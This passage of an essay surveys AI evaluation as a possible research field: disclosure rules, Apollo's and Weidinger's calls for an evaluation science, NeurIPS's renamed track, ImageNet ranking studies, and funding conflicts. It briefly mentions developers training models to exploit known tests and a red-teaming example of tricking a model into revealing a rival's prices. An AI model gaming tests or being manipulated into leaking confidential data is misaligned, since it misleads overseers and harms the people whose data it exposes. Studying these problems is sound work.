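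A sensible compromise is to standardize what evaluators must disclose and let them choose their methods. A disclosure rule can still go out of date if it lists particular settings. The minimal list in *Evaluation Cards* includes temperature but not reasoning effort, which now has a large effect on many scores. If a rule instead required evaluators to disclose the complete request that the harness sent to the model, it would cover any new setting they used.

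## Whether evaluation should be a research field of its own

If official standards mainly cover what evaluators disclose, somebody still has to find out which methods work. Some would leave that research to people who build and use AI, many of whom have done it alongside their other work. Others want evaluation to become a field with its own theory, methods, venues, training and standards. Both sides expect developers to keep testing their models, but they disagree about who should develop the methods and who has the authority to call a test good enough. The contract company faces a small version of this choice when it hires an evaluator, who could be an engineer who has learned some statistics or a measurement specialist who knows less about language models.

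### The case for a separate field

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) was an early call to make evaluation a research field of its own. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, argued that developers had begun to tie release decisions to evaluation results, and that a result that kept a model off the market could cost a company enough to make it go to court. Evaluations of the time would not have held up there. In one study Apollo cites, small changes in prompt format moved open models' scores by up to 76 points. On MMLU, Google's Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 with one prompting technique and lost to it with another, and days later Microsoft set a new record with a third. Apollo's argument still applies, because although prompt wording matters less for today's leading models, the choice of scaffold can still change their scores a great deal.

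Apollo compares evaluation to aviation. Until about 1920, the pioneers were trying to get planes to fly reliably. Over the next thirty years they agreed on basic norms, and from about 1960 regulators enforced standards backed by statistics. A mature science of evaluation might support a claim such as "the bad outcome happens less than once in 10,000 normal uses". Even if the model never failed, an evaluator would need about 30,000 independent tests to make that claim with 95% confidence, and the tests would have to resemble normal use.

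*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that a science has theories that yield testable hypotheses and instruments that give consistent, generalisable results, and that it keeps refining both. AI developers instead tend to discard a benchmark after a few months and build another. Car safety improved through such refinement. The industry first blamed drivers, then turned to seatbelts and the "crashworthiness" of the car, and European rules later widened that idea to include pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluators to learn from real use in the same way. For example, if monitoring showed that programmers often misunderstand AI-written code that works, coding benchmarks should start testing whether code is readable.

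The car example supports regulation at least as much as research, though. The campaigner Ralph Nader, whom Weidinger and colleagues cite, gave much of the credit to enforcement, including recalls of millions of vehicles and tyres, and a research field can't order recalls.

In their 2026 textbook, Truong and Koyejo try to supply the missing theory. They treat evaluation as inference, in which an evaluator observes a system's responses and estimates a property that she can't observe. This requires item response theory and causal inference. Because developers train their models to do well on known tests, it also requires mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who will try to exploit them. Few engineers could learn all this in their spare time, which is probably the best argument for specialists. Koyejo also co-wrote the paper with Weidinger, so the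 two works are not independent.

### What NeurIPS changed

NeurIPS set up its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 for work that didn't fit among papers on new algorithms. Submissions rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS found that 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets, so at most 16% only studied existing ones.

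For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets, and it now describes evaluation as "a scientific object in its own right". Its call for papers invites audits and reproductions of earlier evaluations, studies of saturation, comparisons of evaluation designs, and negative results. A paper needn't introduce a model or beat earlier work. New datasets are still welcome, but their authors must explain which claims the data can support and under what assumptions. A large dataset with no stated problem may fall outside the track. Authors must release their code if their main contribution is software, such as a benchmark suite, but not necessarily if it is an analysis.

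A team that spends a year finding faults in another group's benchmark now has an obvious place to publish, the NeurIPS track on evaluation. But NeurIPS is a machine-learning conference, and the track shares the main track's deadlines and most of its rules. The conference has recognised evaluation as a subject but has not separated it from the people who build models.

### Progress without a theory

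Machine learning advanced for decades with hardly any theory of measurement. Researchers trained models on one part of their data, ranked them on the other and published the test data for everyone to reuse, although statisticians advised locking it away. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt writes, "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning." If this worked so well, builders may never have needed a separate discipline of evaluation.

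The best evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, hired workers through the same service and gave them the original instructions. They then used 10,000 new images to test models from a decade of research.

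| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Every model lost accuracy, but the ranking barely changed. Chance can't explain the drops, because 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. Overfitting to the old test is also unlikely. Later models had more opportunity to overfit, so overfitting should have shrunk their advantage on the new images, but each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, it corresponded to about 1.7. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.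 When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original tests.

Other researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet only in size. Hardt reports that the main models of the ImageNet era, when trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

These results are strong evidence that a flawed test can rank models correctly, but they don't help anyone who needs to know how good a model is. A hospital that requires 80% accuracy would have accepted PNASNet on the old test and rejected it on the new one. Regulators who want to know whether a model crosses a danger threshold have the same problem.

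Hardt also doubts that rankings of language models are as stable, partly because some models' training data contains more material resembling the test than others', and partly because developers now combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard uses each model's average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A leads. Then two weak models are added, and both score between B and A on the third task. A falls from second to fourth on that task, and B takes the overall lead, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed.

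Recent studies suggest that large differences between language models persist when the test changes, but small ones often don't. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models on five benchmarks using only the items that showed little sign of favouring particular model families. The overall rankings hardly changed (correlations of 0.90 to 0.95). But on four of the benchmarks, 31–47% of cross-family pairs that had scored within one point of each other swapped places, far more than when comparable items were chosen at random. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models using different safety tests and scorers. One Gemma model always placed among the three safest, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine places.

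Hardt's remedy for unequal preparation is to train every model on the same task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a form of this that needs no separate training data, and the rankings on two mathematics tests became much more alike. But the scores then measure what a model can do after practice, which may differ from what a buyer gets.

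Hardt writes that the field managed without a theory "mostly by sheer luck", and he wants to give benchmarks a scientific basis. But Recht, Hardt and their colleagues studied benchmarks as machine-learning researchers, so their example is a good argument for more research on evaluation and a weaker one for a separate discipline.

### Standards that come too early

In Apollo's history of aviation, enforceable standards came after decades of experiment. A young field that wants to look mature may skip the experiments and make its existing methods official. Toxicity testing shows how hard such methods can be to replace. Branford and Kraft describe how researchers came to rely on RealToxicityPrompts, which is scored with Perspective API, a commercial service. It became the accepted way to measure toxic language despite its known biases, and large evaluation suites adopted it. The service is due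 to close, so researchers who depend on it will need another scorer.

But researchers made that choice by copying one another to get comparable scores, not because a standards body imposed it. Weak methods can therefore become standard without a separate field, and a field might help replace them if it rewarded people for doing so. Weidinger and colleagues point to thermometers, where conflicting readings led scientists to build better instruments and then to understand temperature better. Whether AI evaluators do the same depends on whether publishing a critique can help a researcher's career as much as publishing a new benchmark, which is why the NeurIPS change matters.

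Waiting for the science to mature also carries a risk. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told US senators that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and needed funding. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as a case for delaying regulation. In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't ask for delay, and he says that funding would make rigorous standards meaningful. But a company that wanted delay could use the same argument for as long as the science remained immature.

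### Specialists who don't know the work

If evaluation became a separate field, its specialists might not know enough about the subjects they test. A measurement specialist who has never managed a supply contract might write a flawless statistical plan but leave the renewal date off the checklist. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but as Abdu and Jacobs note, passing the exam is different from practising law. A separate field would also need reviewers who understand medicine, law and the other areas where people use AI. NeurIPS already struggles to find them, and 11% of the 155 reviewers who answered its 2025 survey had judged papers without directly inspecting the datasets.

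Leaving evaluation to model builders wouldn't solve this, because they usually know no more about supply contracts than statisticians do. The contract test needs someone who understands the model, someone who understands measurement and a professional buyer. Statisticians and doctors design drug trials together in roughly this way.

The need for specialists also depends on what the evaluation is for. Branford and Kraft cite a scheme that separates evaluations for developing a model, choosing one, approving one for use and answering research questions. During development, engineers need an answer within hours and suffer much of the harm from a bad test themselves, so they should keep doing these evaluations. When a model is about to go on sale, its developer has a reason to prefer a test that makes it look good, so an outside specialist is more useful.

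### Who decides what counts as progress

If evaluation became a field of its own, someone would have to decide which tests are good, and those decisions would favour some people over others. Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks already work this way. The best-known ones mostly test English, so researchers who improve models for other languages get little recognition. Small laboratories can't afford the computing power to compete for top scores. Even successful researchers spend their time raising scores on benchmarks they had no part in choosing. This can happen without bad intentions, because reporting a popular score is a sensible choice for each researcher.

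Funding can make the problem worse. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, and the two organisations agreed to keep the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which OpenAI promoted partly on the model's FrontierMath result. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that widespread misconduct would be hard or impossible to prove, so the case shows that the current system allows such arrangements but doesn't show how common they are.

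Abdu and Jacobs worry more that evaluations give AI companies authority they haven't earned. Technical standards earn trust partly through procedure. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, has voting rules, requires balanced representation and has to address opposing views. A developer can write an AI evaluation alone in an afternoon, yet companies and officials talk about evaluations as if they had the same standing as technical standards. A software company that writes a test about child safety comes to look like an authority on children. OpenAI has described itself as "leading the way in safety" on subjects that include child protection and elections, and pointed to its own evaluations among other work.

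These complaints describe a world without an independent field, so they don't count directly against creating one. Independent evaluators could insist that test makers disclose who paid them, and could reject a developer's test. But the new field might have gatekeepers of its own. Weidinger and her nine co-authors work at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic, Hugging Face and three American universities. They concede that "evaluations are not neutral" and suggest starting with high-risk uses, such as medicine and law, or with the most vulnerable people.

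Abdu and Jacobs think that making evaluations more like standards wouldn't solve the problem and could give them more authority than they deserve. They want experts and the people affected to agree on what a system should achieve before anyone designs a test. For the chatbot in the earlier example, security experts, clinicians and patients would first settle what "harmless" means. Reaching agreement is slow and models change within months, so this process suits definitions, which can last for years, better than test items.

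### One field or several?

Burden and colleagues sorted their sample of papers into six traditions, which ask different questions and draw on different disciplines.

| Tradition | Papers | What it asks | How it might test the contract model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | Which system does best under equal conditions? | Score five models on the same hundred contracts |
| Evals | 13 | Can it do harm, or can someone make it do harm? | Try to trick it into revealing a rival's prices |
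| Construct-oriented | 15 | What underlying abilities explain its results? | Estimate its reading comprehension from many tests |
| Exploratory | 18 | Why does it behave as it does? | Move the liability cap to an appendix and see whether it still finds it |
| Real-world impact | 4 | What changes when people use it? | Give half the managers summaries and compare their decisions |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | 10 | Within what limits is it dependable? | Prove that the software can't send a notice without approval |

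(A few papers belong to more than one tradition.)

The traditions disagree about what makes a result useful. A benchmark isn't useful if it gives every model the same score, but a proof that holds for every model would be very useful. In the evals tradition, one serious failure can be enough to show that a system is unsafe, though even a hundred successes can't show that it is safe. Developers of leading models commonly combine benchmarks with evals, but Burden and colleagues found few other combinations of traditions.

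They may have made the divisions look sharper than they are. They deliberately looked for papers that differed from one another, and report that raters disagreed over some ambiguous labels.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* proposes a common framework in which every evaluator specifies the concept, the context and the metric. This works for a benchmark score, a red-teaming success rate or the effect of summaries on managers' decisions, because each is an amount of something in some population. It fits the exploratory tradition less well, since an explanation isn't an amount. Wallach and colleagues would draw on the social sciences, while the verification tradition already belongs to control theory and software engineering. The traditions share a subject and some hard questions about validity, but no single training would prepare someone to work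 in all six. A field that recruits from several disciplines, as public health does, seems more realistic than one with a single method.

### Which marks of a field exist in late 2026

Evaluation researchers share questions, which Apollo reduced to two: whether a test measures the right thing and how far its result can be trusted. Both recur in the work of Weidinger, Truong and Koyejo and in the NeurIPS call for papers. The vocabulary is less settled. The EU AI Act, for example, uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying its risks.

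Methods for handling sampling error, item difficulty and unreliable judges are well developed. But researchers have no accepted theory of which abilities models have, and they still disagree about whether psychometrics suits models. Truong and Koyejo list agents among the field's open challenges, although many evaluators now need to test agents most.

The NeurIPS track is an established venue, with 2,680 reviewers in 2025. Governments have begun to write guidance, and AISI reports that the international network of institutes, founded in 2024, met alongside another machine-learning conference in Seoul this year. Training has only just started and is not yet enough to make evaluation a profession. Students can use Truong and Koyejo's textbook, which accompanies a Stanford course, or Hardt (2025), *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

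Cumulative results are harder to find, because a finding about one model goes out of date when the developer replaces it. The work on ImageNet rankings is an exception, since later researchers repeated and extended it. Mathematical results also last. Hardt's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that benchmark makers with unreliable annotators should collect one label for each of many items instead of several labels for fewer. Another proof shows that progress can stall after a few rounds on dynamic benchmarks, in which people keep adding items that the current model gets wrong. Hardt also reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the LLM judging it, adding the judge's verdicts to a set of human labels helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

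Evaluation's weakest claim to being a field of its own is independent funding. Governments pay for the institutes in the international network and for tools such as Inspect, but Apollo appealed for money to AI companies as well as public funders. Evaluations also now need more money and computing. Researchers could once run GLUE on a laptop in a few hours. In 2022, one run of HELM, Stanford's broad comparison of 30 language models, required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialised chips. Anthropic and Microsoft let the team use their models for free, so even a university's evaluation depended partly on help from the companies whose models it compared.
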